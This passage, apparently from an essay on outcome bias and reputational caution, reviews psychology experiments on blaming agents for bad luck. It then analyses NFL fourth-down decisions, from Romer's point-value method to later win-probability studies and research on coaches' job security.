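The experiment also bears on Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen. Across all the gambles, the rating of a man who gambled differed by 9.9 points depending on whether he won or lost. If he declined, his rating differed by 5.0 points depending on whether he would have won or lost. The students knew the result equally well in both cases, but gave it about half as much weight when the man had declined the gamble.

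The strongest support for Keynes comes from a medical case in another of these experiments, with 41 students. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reached 20%. A positive X-ray would have raised it to only about 17%, which was too low to justify immediate treatment. Since the X-ray also carried a cost and some danger, the physician should not have ordered it. In some versions the physician ordered it anyway, and it came back negative.

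| The physician's choice | Rating if the woman had no cancer | Rating if she had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the useless X-ray | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Did not order it | −1.0 | −9.3 |

A physician who ordered the useless X-ray and missed a cancer scored higher than one who rightly skipped it and whose patient was healthy. If the X-ray counts as the conventional precaution, this closely matches Keynes's remark that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. Baron and Hershey found a similar pattern when they used the same cases with 29 other students.

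The students probably did not work out that the test was useless, so they may have thought they were marking the physician down for negligence rather than boldness. The physician is marked down either way. An agent who calculates the odds correctly can still choose badly to avoid blame from observers who have not. Miscalculation and concern for reputation are usually rival explanations of a safe choice, but here the observers' miscalculation would create the reputational risk.

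Ratings are easy to give, but a principal's real power is to stop using an agent. In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing decks of cards for both of them, where each would win $20 for a red card. The students then said how willing they would be to let that person choose again. After two wins, 18 of 56 became more willing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

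In half of these stories, the other student began with a deck of unknown composition and then switched to one that was half red. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was poor, but less sense after a red card. The losers had therefore made the better decisions, but the participants still trusted them less.

### Paying agents for luck

All of these students were judging imaginary people. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) tested whether people would use real money to punish real agents for bad luck. An agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of a principal, who received the proceeds. The experimenters then rolled a die in public to determine the lottery's outcome, even if the agent had chosen the safe payment. The principal then divided up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a randomly selected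 third person. The principal gained nothing by giving the agent less, and everyone could see that the agent had not influenced the die.

Principals paid agents less when the option they had chosen did worse than the other one. This happened both to agents who chose the lottery and lost and to agents who played safe when the lottery would have won. Playing safe did not protect agents from blame, because the principal always learned the lottery's outcome. The pattern persisted in further sessions in which paying the agent cost the principal money, and in sessions of 25 rounds instead of 10.

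This is a problem for any general claim that caution protects reputations. The protection depends partly on people not knowing how the alternative would have turned out, which is easier to find out in some fields than in others. Clients can look up the price of a share their fund manager did not buy, but nobody can replay a football match with a different decision.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that principals were applying a habit that works well elsewhere. An employer who cannot see how hard people work has to reward good results and penalise bad ones, even knowing that some bad results are due to luck. The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?*, a summary of the research, gives the example of a risky venture that pays $30 rather than nothing. Outside the laboratory, that payoff would usually suggest that the venture had been promising from the start and that an agent who passed it up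 had not looked carefully.

### Blame for doing nothing

Observers also compare a decision with what they consider normal. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller developed this idea in their 1986 norm theory. People react more strongly to a bad result if they can easily imagine it turning out differently, and an unusual cause is easier to imagine away than a usual one. In an example Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave in 1982, Paul considers switching his shares to another company but keeps them, while George switches his. Both end up $1,200 worse off than if they had done the opposite. Most people think George feels more regret.

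Many later studies also found more regret after action than after inaction, which seems to favour leaving things alone. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, argued that this happens only when there was no reason to act. They described two football coaches whose teams both lost 3–0. One had brought in three new players for the match, and the other had kept the same team. The researchers varied what they said about the previous match. They asked 165 Dutch students which coach would feel more regret, and asked 75 others to rate each coach's responsibility for the defeat from 1 to 7.

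| Previous match | Students who expected more regret from the coach who made changes | Responsibility of the coach who made changes | Responsibility of the coach who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams won 4–0 | 50 of 55 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Not mentioned | 41 of 55 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both teams lost 4–0 | 18 of 55 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

After a win, the students held the coach who changed the team more responsible. After a heavy defeat, they held the coach who kept the same team more responsible, by an even larger margin. In a further experiment, 100 students read about amateur teams that had lost their previous game either to other amateurs or to professionals. When the defeat was by amateurs, 42 of 50 students put more responsibility on the coach who changed nothing, compared with 28 of 50 when it was by professionals, which is not significantly different from an even split. Losing to a much better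 team is no reason to change the players, so doing nothing seemed less strange.

The students were judging imaginary coaches and were not asked whether either coach should lose his job. Still, their answers show that the conventional choice can be to act. Researchers have since applied the same idea to goalkeepers, who nearly always dive at penalties.

Struggling agents may also take more chances for a reason other than the threat of dismissal. If Zeelenberg and colleagues are right, even a coach with complete job security might make changes after a bad defeat, because observers would blame him more if he didn't. Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2015 study in which Lefgren, Platt and Price found that basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one. A test of gambling for resurrection would therefore have to compare secure and insecure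 coaches after similar defeats.

### Choosing a harder task to impress

Katok and Siemsen (2011), in *Why Genius Leads to Adversity*, measured how agents respond to being judged, whereas the experiments described so far measured what observers think. They found that concern for reputation made agents bolder. They recruited 192 people in Cologne as agents and principals, and told each agent whether they were highly capable or less capable. In each of 48 rounds, an agent chose an easy or a difficult task. Agents did no real work, and their chance of success depended on their type and the task. The principal saw the result and each type's chance of success at the chosen task, then set the agent's pay. Principals earned most by matching pay to the probability that the agent was highly capable, so agents had reason to look capable.

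Some of the odds made the difficult task attractive to capable agents. In one case, they were certain to succeed at the easy task and had an 80% chance at the difficult one, while less capable agents had a 50% chance at the easy task and no chance at the difficult one. By Bayes' rule, success at the easy task gives an agent a reputation of 0.67, because many less capable agents succeed at it too. Success at the difficult task proves ability, so choosing it raises a capable agent's expected reputation from 0.67 to 0.83, even with a 20% risk of failure.

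Less capable agents sometimes gained from difficulty for a different reason. With another set of odds, capable agents often failed at the difficult task too, so failing at it was weaker evidence of low ability. That failure should lower an agent's reputation from 0.5 to only 0.39, compared with 0.21 for failing at the easy task.

The agents responded much as the theory predicted. When their pay depended on how capable they looked, highly capable agents succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 89% when it depended on their chance of success. For less capable agents, the figures were 44% and 58%. Concern for reputation also reduced value here, but by making agents too bold.

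Katok and Siemsen then let some principals see both tasks available to the agent, not just the one chosen. Capable agents behaved much as before. Less capable agents took the difficult task less often when it served mainly as an excuse (22% of the time instead of 36%), and their success rate rose from 44% to 52%. They did not imitate the capable agents completely, perhaps because the principals were too easily impressed. Agents who chose the difficult task received about four percentage points more, whatever the result. A small bonus for success raised the less capable agents' success rate to 53% but did not change what the capable ones chose.

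A bonus for success makes experts bolder in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, but it made some agents more cautious in Katok and Siemsen's study. These results are consistent, because in both cases the bonus encourages the choice more likely to earn it. Only the risky option can earn the bonus in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, whereas Katok and Siemsen's agents could earn one at either task and were more likely to do so at the easy one.

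Both tasks in the experiment tested the agent's ability, and nobody could decline to be tested. The experiment therefore left out the option that most tempts a cautious manager, a safe project that reveals nothing about ability, so it does not show that people with career concerns are generally too bold. The Bayesian example of the manager at risk of dismissal relied on such a project. A company that wants bolder managers might therefore do better to make the safe project more revealing than to promise forgiveness for failure.

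### When observers punish, excuse or admire a failed risk

The results for employees and gamblers conflict less than they seem to. Failed risk-takers in the office looked more foolish than their cautious colleagues, as we would expect from Baron and Hershey, but they also looked much more enterprising. Observers can criticise a decision and still think more highly of the person who made it. The job probably determines which opinion matters more. A junior employee hoping for promotion has to show initiative, and one small failure may help their reputation. A surgeon or a fund manager has presumably shown enough initiative already, and patients or clients care more about their judgement.

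Observers therefore seem most likely to admire someone who took a risk and failed when the failure does little harm and everyone can see that others had the same chance and refused it. Observers are more forgiving when the task was known to be difficult, when earlier failures called for a change, or when the alternative was also a gamble. They are harsher when the agent gave up a sure thing or changed something that was working, and perhaps when the agent was deciding for somebody else. Caution loses much of its appeal if observers learn what the bold choice would have achieved.

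Most of these observers were students or online volunteers, and experienced principals may judge better. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Liaw and colleagues (2019) suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias. They also cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to people's intentions reduced the bias. A board that wrote down the reasons for a project before it began might therefore judge the project more fairly if it failed.

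Keynes's own comparison remains largely untested. Testing it would require an experiment in which one agent takes the better odds and fails alone, another takes the worse odds and fails alongside everyone else, and a principal who knows the odds decides which of them to keep. The study of the useless X-ray comes closest, but the students in it had to work out for themselves that the X-ray was useless, and no physician's job depended on their answers.

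## Fourth down in American football: measuring the cost of caution

The experiments above gave observers the odds. Outside the laboratory, someone has to estimate them, and caution is excessive only if the risky choice would have given better results on average. Few firms could work out how much their managers' caution has hurt results, but professional American football is easier to study. Coaches in the National Football League (NFL) face the same fourth-down choice several times a game, the league publishes a record of every play, and the teams that employ them want to win.

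### The rules of fourth down

The field is 100 yards long, and each team tries to move the ball over the goal line that its opponent defends. The team with the ball has four plays, called downs, to gain 10 yards. If it succeeds, it earns a "first down", which starts a new set of four. "Fourth and 2" means a team is on the last of its four plays and still needs 2 yards. Yard lines are numbered from each goal line up to 50 at midfield, so a team's own 20 is 20 yards from the goal line it defends.

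A team that gets the ball across the opponent's goal line scores a touchdown, which earns 6 points, and an extra kick almost always adds a seventh. On fourth down the coach can have the team punt, which gives the opponent the ball much farther back. If the goalposts are close enough, the team can kick a field goal for 3 points. Or it can "go for it" by running an ordinary play. If that play falls short, the opponent takes over where the play ended, often in a good position to score. After a touchdown or a field goal, the team that scored kicks off to the other.

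### Romer's method

The economist David Romer wanted to know whether competition forces firms to make the best available decisions. Football coaches seemed likely to make them, since they earned about $3 million a year and more than a fifth lost or left their jobs annually. Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, found that coaches systematically departed from the choices that would win the most games. His July 2005 draft describes the method in full.

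He first gave every position on the field a value in points. The value of a first down at a given spot is the average amount by which the team with the ball goes on to outscore an equally good opponent. This depends on what happens next, so each value depends on the others:

value now = average of (points scored before the next situation + value of the next situation)

The last term is negative if the opponent has the ball. One way to solve this is to start with every value at zero, work out the averages from real games, put the results back into the formula and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Romer used a regression that gives the same answers, and smoothed the results so that neighbouring yard lines had similar values.

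His data were 11,112 situations from the first quarters of 732 games played between 1998 and 2000. Points are a good stand-in for the chance of winning early in a game, but not near the end. For example, a team that trails by two with seconds left needs a field goal and gains almost nothing extra from a touchdown.

A first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points, because the opponent is more likely to score next. The value reaches zero at about the team's own 15, then rises by one point about every 18 yards, and is 5.55 points one yard from the opponent's goal line. Receiving the kickoff after a score is worth 0.6 points to the opponent, which reduces the net value of a field goal to 2.4 points and of a touchdown to 6.4.

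Next, Romer estimated the value of kicking by averaging what followed 2,560 actual kicks. Between a team's own 10-yard line and midfield, kicking was worth about 2.1 points more than giving the opponent the ball where it lay, the equivalent of a 38-yard punt. Around the opponent's 33-yard line, the advantage fell to 1.5 points, because field goals from there often miss and punts gain little ground.

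Attempts were harder to value because coaches made only 118 of them in the sample. Romer instead used 4,733 third-down plays and calculated what each would have been worth on fourth down. Away from the goal line, teams succeeded 64% of the time with 1 yard to go, 44% with 5 yards and 34% with 10.

The last step was to compare the two values at each spot. In its own half, a team did better on average by going for it with less than about 4 yards to go. The limit rose to 9.8 yards at the opponent's 33 and fell to 4 at the 21. Inside the 5, going for it was always better.

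The midfield case shows why the limits are so generous. With 3 or 4 yards to go at the 50, an attempt works about half the time, so each team is about equally likely to end up with the ball. But the attempt moves the ball forward by about 6 yards on average, which gives the attacking team a slight advantage. A punt would give the opponent a first down at about its own 14, where neither team has an advantage.

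### What the coaches did

Romer calculated that kicking was the better choice on 1,604 fourth downs, and teams went for it on only 9 of them. He calculated that going for it was better on another 1,068, but teams kicked on 959 of those.

The clearest example is fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain and has a net value of 2.4 points. A touchdown has a net value of 6.4, and even a failed attempt is worth about 1.5, because it leaves the opponent pinned against its own goal line. If p is the chance of a touchdown, the attempt is better when:

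6.4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 2.4

This holds when p is above about 18%. Teams score about 45% of the time from there, so an attempt is worth about 3.7 points. Each extra point early in a game adds about 2.3 percentage points to a team's win probability. Going for it therefore adds about 3 percentage points, a large gain for one play, but teams kicked all nine times they faced this choice.

| Fourth down | Success rate needed | Estimated success rate | Win probability added by an attempt | What teams did |
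|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yards from the goal line | 18% | 45% | 3 percentage points | Kicked every time |
| 1 yard from the goal line | 16% | 62% | 5 percentage points | Kicked about half the time |
| 1 yard to go, between the opponent's 35 and 40 | 39% | 64% | 2.5 percentage points | Kicked about half the time |

Most of the mistaken kicks gave up fewer points than these. The average was 0.35 points, and a team made about two such kicks in every three first quarters, so it lost 0.23 points per first quarter, or half a percentage point of win probability. Romer multiplied by four to estimate the loss over a whole game and got 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one win every three 16-game seasons. The multiplication is rough, since the best choice later in a game depends on the score and the clock, but coaches were almost as cautious in the later quarters.

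### Whether the coaches had good reasons

Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the kicks, because a football game has only two results that matter. Suppose a coach values a win at 1 and a loss at −10. With one yard to go between the opponent's 35 and 40, Romer put a team's win probability at about 51% if it punted and 53% if it went for it. The punt is then worth an average of −4.39 to the coach, and the attempt is worth −4.17. Anyone who prefers winning to losing should choose the higher win probability, however much they dread losing. The exception is a coach who also dislikes swings in the team's chances during the game, a possibility Romer takes seriously.

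Romer also tested whether coaches might have reason to avoid risk because the first three points matter more to winning than the next four. He added together the first-half scores of pairs of games with similar betting odds, which gave him 26,718 artificial final scores that late-game tactics had barely affected. Three extra points early in a game raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, and seven raised it by 16.2. A touchdown therefore raised the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as a field goal did, slightly more than the ratio of their points. Teams that were losing had even more reason to gamble. By the first-quarter figures, teams that were behind but still in the game should have gone for it on 1,147 of 3,065 later fourth downs, but they made only 596 attempts.

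Coaches often say that a failed attempt gives the other team momentum. Romer tested this by looking at what happened after 636 very bad plays, such as losing the ball with little ground gained, and after 628 touchdowns. Over the next three situations, teams did about as well as their field position predicted. In the largest deviation, which was not statistically significant, the team that had just lost the ball did slightly better than expected, the opposite of what momentum would predict.

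Selection could also have distorted the values, since good teams spend more time near their opponents' goal line. Romer re-estimated the values without the most unequal third of games. Except at a team's own 1- and 2-yard lines, no value changed by more than 0.08 points, and the changes did not follow the pattern that selection would produce.

A more serious objection is that coaches have private information about their chances. But in their own half, teams went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs where Romer recommended it. If coaches were using private information well, they must have known nearly every time that their chances were far below average, and the few attempts they made should have gone far better than average. Romer checked 1,338 attempts from all parts of the game except the last two minutes of each half, and their results almost exactly matched the predictions based on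 third-down plays.

That comparison also supports Romer's use of third-down plays, which Adams (2006) disputed in *Estimating the Value of "Going For It" (When No One Does)*. Adams, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, reanalysed Romer's data in three ways. Real fourth-down attempts, adjusted for selection, gave success rates within 1.5 percentage points of Romer's. Simulated plays in the video game *Madden NFL 07* were also broadly consistent with his rates. But success rates were much lower in a game-theoretic model where both teams adjust their tactics because failure does more harm on fourth down. At those rates, teams were generally right to kick in their own half. For example, the model favours punting with 3 yards to go on a team's own 20, where Romer found that teams should always go for it.

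Later data favour Romer on this point. Brill and Wyner (2024), in *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*, found that between 2006 and 2021 teams with 5 yards to go succeeded on 43.4% of third downs and 42.7% of fourth downs. The similarity is not conclusive, because coaches choose when to attempt a fourth down, but weaker teams made more of those attempts, which would tend to lower the fourth-down rate. Even if Adams's model is right about the 512 cases in a team's own half, Romer's sample contains another 556 fourth downs where an attempt was better, and teams kicked on 454 of them.

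### The distance the records left out

Later analysts mostly replaced points with win probability, which lets them study the whole game. They fit a statistical model to past games to estimate how often a team wins from a given score, time remaining and field position. The value of an attempt is the average of the win probabilities after success and after failure, weighted by the chance of each.

Yam and Lopez used this approach in 2019. They matched fourth downs on which a team kicked when the model favoured an attempt with similar ones on which a team went for it. Plays were similar if a coach had about the same estimated probability of going for it, given the score, the time left and other recorded facts. They concluded that a bolder policy would have been worth about 0.4 wins per team per year, close to Romer's figure.

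Lopez, who worked for the NFL, then found a flaw in this comparison. League staff record the distance needed in whole yards, and "fourth and 1" covers anything from an inch to almost 2 yards. In *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, Lopez (2019) used location data from a radio chip in the ball to measure the exact distance to the line the team had to reach. On plays recorded as fourth and 1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards and teams that kicked needed 0.98. The difference matters because teams succeeded about 79% of the time with inches to go, but only about 55% at the longest distances recorded as fourth and 1.

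The matching had made the problem worse. When a coach went for it even though the score, the clock and the field position all favored a kick, the ball was probably very close to the first-down line. In these situations, teams that went for it were more than half a yard closer than the teams matched with them.

Lopez repeated the analysis for the 2017 to 2019 seasons. Bolder play was worth 0.35 wins a year when distances were rounded but 0.22 when they were exact, so rounding had produced roughly 40% of the apparent benefit. On plays where teams had kicked, the average gain from going for it fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percentage points of win probability (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4). Part of the apparent timidity therefore reflected the exact distance, which coaches could see from the sideline but the rounded data left out.

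This problem should affect Romer's estimates less, because teams cannot decline to play third down, so his success rates do not come only from teams that liked their chances. In his clearest cases, the expected success rate is also well above what a team needs. With 1 yard to go between the opponent's 35 and 40, a team needs to succeed 39% of the time to justify going for it, and by Lopez's figures even the longest fourth-and-1 plays succeed about 55% of the time.

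Attempts differ from kicks in more than distance. Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, analysed fourth downs from 2014 to 2021 with a statistical model that estimates the decision and the result together. When coaches had a real choice, the teams that went for it were more likely to succeed than other teams would have been. Teams that had to go for it because of the score were less likely to. Success rates based only on attempts are therefore too high at short distances and too low at long ones. Models that use these rates recommend too many attempts with a yard or two to go and perhaps too few with eight. The two biases may also have offset each other in Romer's check of 1,338 attempts, which mixed chosen attempts with forced ones. If so, that check was weaker evidence against private information than it seemed.

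In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured caution differently. They assumed that coaches chose well by some standard and looked for the standard that best fitted their decisions from 2014 to 2022. They found that coaches acted as if they judged each option by how it turns out when things go fairly badly, rather than by its average result. Coaches were most cautious in their own half, where none was estimated to tolerate more risk than a policy of maximising average points. The gap narrowed over the period. Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that the biases Lopez and Daly-Grafstein found may exaggerate the difference between coaches and the win-probability model used for comparison.

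### How many recommendations are reliable

Win-probability models also learn from fewer results than the size of their datasets suggests. A typical dataset contains 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same winner. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured the effect with an invented sport in which the ball moves one yard left or right at random. The rules were simple enough to calculate the true win probability at every moment and compare it with the model's estimate. Because plays shared results, the data held only about as much information as half that number of independent plays. The range around an estimate had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true probability 90% of the time.

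That is wider than the gap between the best two options on most fourth downs. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, estimated that the best option beat the next best by less than 4 percentage points on 87% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, and by less than 1 point on 44%. The errors partly cancel when a model compares two options in the same game, so it is more useful to ask how often the recommendation would change with different data.

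To find out, they built 101 new datasets by drawing games at random from the historical record, with repeats allowed, and then drawing possessions the same way within each game. They refitted the whole model to each dataset and counted how many versions gave the same best choice. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83% of versions gave it and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. By this measure, 48% of recommendations were confident and 27% were uncertain.

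In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots trailed by 4 points and faced fourth and 3, 17 yards from the goal line. A popular public model by the analyst Ben Baldwin rated going for it a strong choice, worth 3.6 percentage points of win probability more than a field goal. Brill and colleagues put the gain at 1.1 points, with a range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 5. The kick came out ahead in 44% of their refitted models, so choosing it would not be fair grounds for calling a coach timid.

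The confident recommendations are a better test of the coaches because those decisions should have been the easiest to get right. Coaches kicked 91% of the time when a kick was clearly right, but went for it only 49% of the time when an attempt was clearly right. Noise in the model alone would not produce such a lopsided record, but a systematic bias could produce some of it. Refitting a model to reshuffled data shows how much its recommendations depend on chance, but not whether they are all biased in the same direction. One possible source of bias is that the public records these models use round the distance to whole yards, so some of the apparent mistakes were probably long fourth-and-1s on which the coach was right to kick.

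Romer's estimates are less noisy because points are much more plentiful than wins. The standard errors of his values were below 0.1 points, except at positions near the goal lines. But because he measured points, he could study only the part of the game in which points are a good guide to winning.

### How much of the finding survives

Romer's conclusion that teams kicked too often has held up, but his estimates of exactly when they should have gone for it are less certain. The evidence for going for it is strongest with a yard or two to go near the opponent's goal line, where no plausible correction would bring a 45% chance of success below the 18% that a team needs. It is weakest with 3 or 4 yards to go in a team's own half, where going for it and punting were close in value even by Romer's estimates, and a modestly lower success rate would make punting the better choice.

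Caution also probably lost teams fewer games than early estimates suggested. Lopez's corrected figure of 0.22 wins a year amounts to one extra win every four or five seasons, though it covers 2017 to 2019, when coaches were already somewhat bolder than those Romer studied. An owner would struggle to notice such a small loss among injuries, lucky bounces and changes of player. Even a mild fear of blame would be enough to make a coach prefer the kick, since on a typical fourth down the safe choice lowered the team's chance of winning by only a couple of percentage points.

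## Fourth down in American football: testing the blame explanation

The coaches Romer studied gave up wins by kicking, although their teams paid them well to win and they could easily have copied anyone who did better. Romer ends his paper with two broad explanations. One could include blame, but neither is specifically about it.

### Dislike of falling behind, or poor calculation

Perhaps somebody dislikes seeing the team's chances fall during a game, apart from disliking defeat. Romer does not assume that this person is the coach. If fans feel this way and it affects ticket sales, cautious teams may be losing games but maximising profits. If owners do, they are accepting fewer wins in return for peace of mind. Coaches and players might accept lower pay in return for playing safe, or they might follow their own preference against the owner's interests. The blame explanation requires an agent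 who lets the principal down, which happens only in this last case.

Alternatively, coaches may want to win but calculate badly. Running a football team takes many skills besides statistics, and a coach without statistical training has little reason to think it would help. Such a coach relies on experience and intuition, which may include a caution that makes sense elsewhere. Coaches may also remember failed attempts more readily than successful ones, and so underestimate their chances.

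Romer tests the size of these effects on fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, early in the game. A team that punts has a 51% chance of winning. A team that goes for it succeeds 64% of the time, which raises its chance of winning to 57%, and fails 36% of the time, which lowers it to 47%. Compared with punting, the attempt offers:

average gain = 0.64 × (57 − 51) = 3.8 percentage points

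average loss = 0.36 × (51 − 47) = 1.4 percentage points

A coach would have to weight losses about 2.7 times as heavily as gains to be indifferent between punting and going for it. Romer rounds this to roughly three and considers it very large. A miscalculation would also have to be large, because a coach who cared only about winning wouldn't punt unless he thought the chance of success was below 40%, when it was really 64%.

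Blame could explain the same punt with less strained assumptions. Suppose that a coach wants to win, that a successful attempt earns him no praise, and that a failed one brings criticism. The attempt adds about 2.4 points of win probability on average and fails 36% of the time. He will punt if the criticism bothers him more than losing about 6.7 points of win probability (2.4/0.36), which is equivalent to a one-in-fifteen chance of losing a game he would otherwise have won.

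The two motives also predict the most caution in different situations. A coach who dislikes falling behind cares how far the team's chances drop after a failure, whereas a coach who fears blame cares more about how often attempts fail. On fourth down two yards from the goal line, 55% of attempts fail, but a failure leaves the team's chance of winning only about 2 percentage points lower than a field goal would. To kick there, a coach would have to weight losses 3.6 times as heavily as gains, but would need to dread criticism slightly less than in the midfield example. Coaches kicked all nine times at the 2-yard line and only about half the time in the midfield example, as fear of blame would predict.

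Nine kicks are weak evidence, however, and some of the midfield attempts probably came with only inches to go. Romer also suggests that coaches may overvalue points scored immediately. This would favour field goals but cannot explain punts from around midfield, which score nothing.

### Why the mistakes run one way

Romer discusses reputational herding only in a footnote. He writes that if coaches who depart from standard practice lose more from failure than they gain from success, any deviation from the best strategy will reinforce itself. But this would preserve any bad convention. If most coaches went for it too often, a coach who punted and lost would stand out. Herding can therefore magnify a mistake, but it doesn't explain why coaches err toward caution.

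Romer also considers whether kicking was right when offences were weaker and coaches have not adjusted since. He doubts this because Virgil Carter and Robert Machol had found the same caution in a study published in 1978, so the adjustment would have to be extremely slow. But the historical explanation and herding are stronger combined, because history could explain why the convention favoured kicking and herding could explain why it lasted so long.

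Visibility is another answer to Romer's objection. Spectators see a failed attempt but not the first down a team might have gained if it hadn't punted, so coaches would lean towards kicking even if they had no convention to follow.

The journalist Michael Lewis, in ESPN's *If I Only Had The Nerve*, also thought the decision drew too much attention for a coach's comfort, mainly from other coaches. He argued that fans usually shout for the attempt on short fourth downs, owners leave tactics alone, and coaches regard the media with contempt. But coaches depend on one another for jobs, and one who goes for it far more often than his peers calls their intelligence into question. They will accuse him of malpractice if he fails and call him a gambler even if he succeeds. Keynes said much the same of long-term investors. Lewis offers no data on whether bold coaches find it harder to get hired.

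He does report that some team executives had examined Romer's work and that nobody had found a serious flaw in it. Yet the average team went for it 14.5 times in 2005, down from 15.1 in 2001, before Romer circulated the paper. Bill Cowher, who then coached the Pittsburgh Steelers, objected that "that one time it doesn't work could cost your team a football game", and that the coach, unlike the professor, has to live with it. His answer is consistent with fear of blame, but a coach who had misunderstood the argument might say the same thing, since punting can also lose a game.

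### Belichick's failed attempt at Indianapolis

In 2009 Bill Belichick's New England Patriots had a narrow lead late in a game at Indianapolis when they faced fourth and 2. Belichick went for it, the play failed, and the Patriots lost. Kelly's *Far Afield* recounts the reaction, which one national columnist summed up as "fourth-and-jackass". Belichick had already won three Super Bowls, the league's championship game, as head coach. *Scorecasting*, by Tobias Moskowitz and Jon Wertheim, put the Patriots' chance of winning at 81% if they went for it and 72% if they punted.

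On these figures, a coach facing 100 such decisions would lose 19 games if he always went for it and 28 if he always punted. A coach who wanted only to minimise criticism would still punt if a loss after an attempt brought more than about 1.5 times the blame of a loss after a punt. The advantage of going for it, 9 percentage points, is much larger here than on most fourth downs, although the work of Brill and colleagues gives reason to treat both percentages as inexact.

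The reaction shows that a sound decision can bring a coach public ridicule. It cannot show how much of that ridicule he would have avoided by punting, because nobody knows what the same critics would have written if Indianapolis had received a punt and then scored. Many of them probably believed that punting gave the better chance of winning. If so, Belichick was like the physician who skips a useless X-ray and is criticized by people who think it was necessary.

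The prospect of blame did not stop Belichick either. Kelly reports that he went for it more often than any other NFL coach. Moskowitz and Wertheim attribute this to the safety his championships gave him. He had seldom taken such risks in his earlier, less successful job in Cleveland. Whatever the episode did to his reputation, he did not lose his job over it and stayed in charge of the Patriots until January 2024.

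### Coaches who expect to lose their jobs

Belichick's change between Cleveland and New England could have many causes, including what he learned in between. Owens and Roach (2018), in *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, looked for the same pattern among college head coaches. They used historical data to estimate each coach's preseason chances of being fired or promoted at the end of the season. They compared these estimates with the coaches' fourth-down decisions, controlling for other relevant information. Coaches more likely to be fired attempted fewer fourth downs, and those more likely to be promoted attempted more.

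This is the best evidence in football that career concerns affect how cautious coaches are, because miscalculation and a fixed dislike of risk should not vary with job security.

But the result is the opposite of gambling for resurrection. The two may both hold if most of the threatened coaches still had a reasonable chance of keeping their jobs. In the Bayesian example, only the manager who could not keep the job by playing safe took the gamble, and a coach with a one-in-three chance of dismissal may not be in that position. If few coaches begin a season with almost no hope of staying, some of them could easily be gambling without much effect on the average across all coaches.

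A coach who punts still wins or loses the game, whereas the manager in that example could choose a safe project that revealed nothing. If employers judged coaches by results alone, a coach at risk of being fired should want the higher win probability even more than a secure one. His caution makes sense only if he expects a failed attempt to hurt him more than the loss alone would, or if he has misjudged the odds. The finding is therefore better evidence for the blame explanation than a simple link between insecurity and caution would be.

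Other explanations remain possible. Coaches in danger of being fired tend to have weaker teams, which may be less likely to succeed on fourth down in ways the data do not fully capture. Cautious coaches may put their jobs at risk by winning less. People under pressure may fall back on habit, regardless of how they expect others to judge them.

The bolder coaches are easier to explain. A coach whom bigger programmes are considering has more to gain from a striking success, so G is higher and the threshold L/(G + L) is lower. He may also worry less about dismissal because he could find another job. Zwiebel's model predicts boldness among both the strongest and the weakest agents, but Owens and Roach did not find it among the weakest. Their evidence comes from college football, and NFL coaches may face different pressures.

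### Whether failed attempts lead to dismissal

Owens and Roach measured how the risk of dismissal affects coaches' decisions, but not whether those decisions affect who gets dismissed. Coaches could fear being fired for failed attempts even if that never happens. A researcher could test this by comparing coaches who had the same number of sensible attempts and the same number of wins, but different failure rates on those attempts. The study would need many seasons because, at the turnover Romer reported, only six or seven of the NFL's 32 head coaches leave each year, and losing records probably explain most of the departures.

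A few prominent careers suggest that the punishment is now mild, at least for coaches who win. In the game that decided a Super Bowl place after the 2023 season, Dan Campbell's Detroit Lions led by 17 points at halftime. Campbell twice went for it within field-goal range. Both attempts failed, and Detroit lost by 3. Newsday (2026) reports that Campbell said he would do it again, and that the Lions kept playing aggressively. Ben Johnson, who ran the team's offence that day, became head coach of the Chicago Bears a year later and took the approach with him.

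Both men had helped turn a poor team into a good one, so their reputations could withstand some failed gambles. They are also the bold coaches people remember. A coach who was just as bold with a losing team and then disappeared from the league would be much harder to find.

### Decisions after an earlier failure

Coaches also become more cautious within a single game. In *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, Roach and Owens (2024) found that earlier fourth-down failures influenced NFL coaches more than earlier successes did. The findings suggest that this led to worse decisions later in the game. The pattern came mainly from head coaches with a background in coaching offence.

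Roach and Owens think the cause is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They also find the pattern consistent with a belief in momentum, for which Romer found no support. Either would be a form of miscalculation. But they add that coaches from an offensive background may be more accountable for the details of fourth-down plays, which suggests that fear of blame could also explain the pattern. If a coach helped design the play that failed, critics can blame him for both the decision and the play, and a second failure in the same game would make the criticism worse. The data on decisions fit either account, because a coach who has lost confidence in the play and one who fears criticism will both punt.

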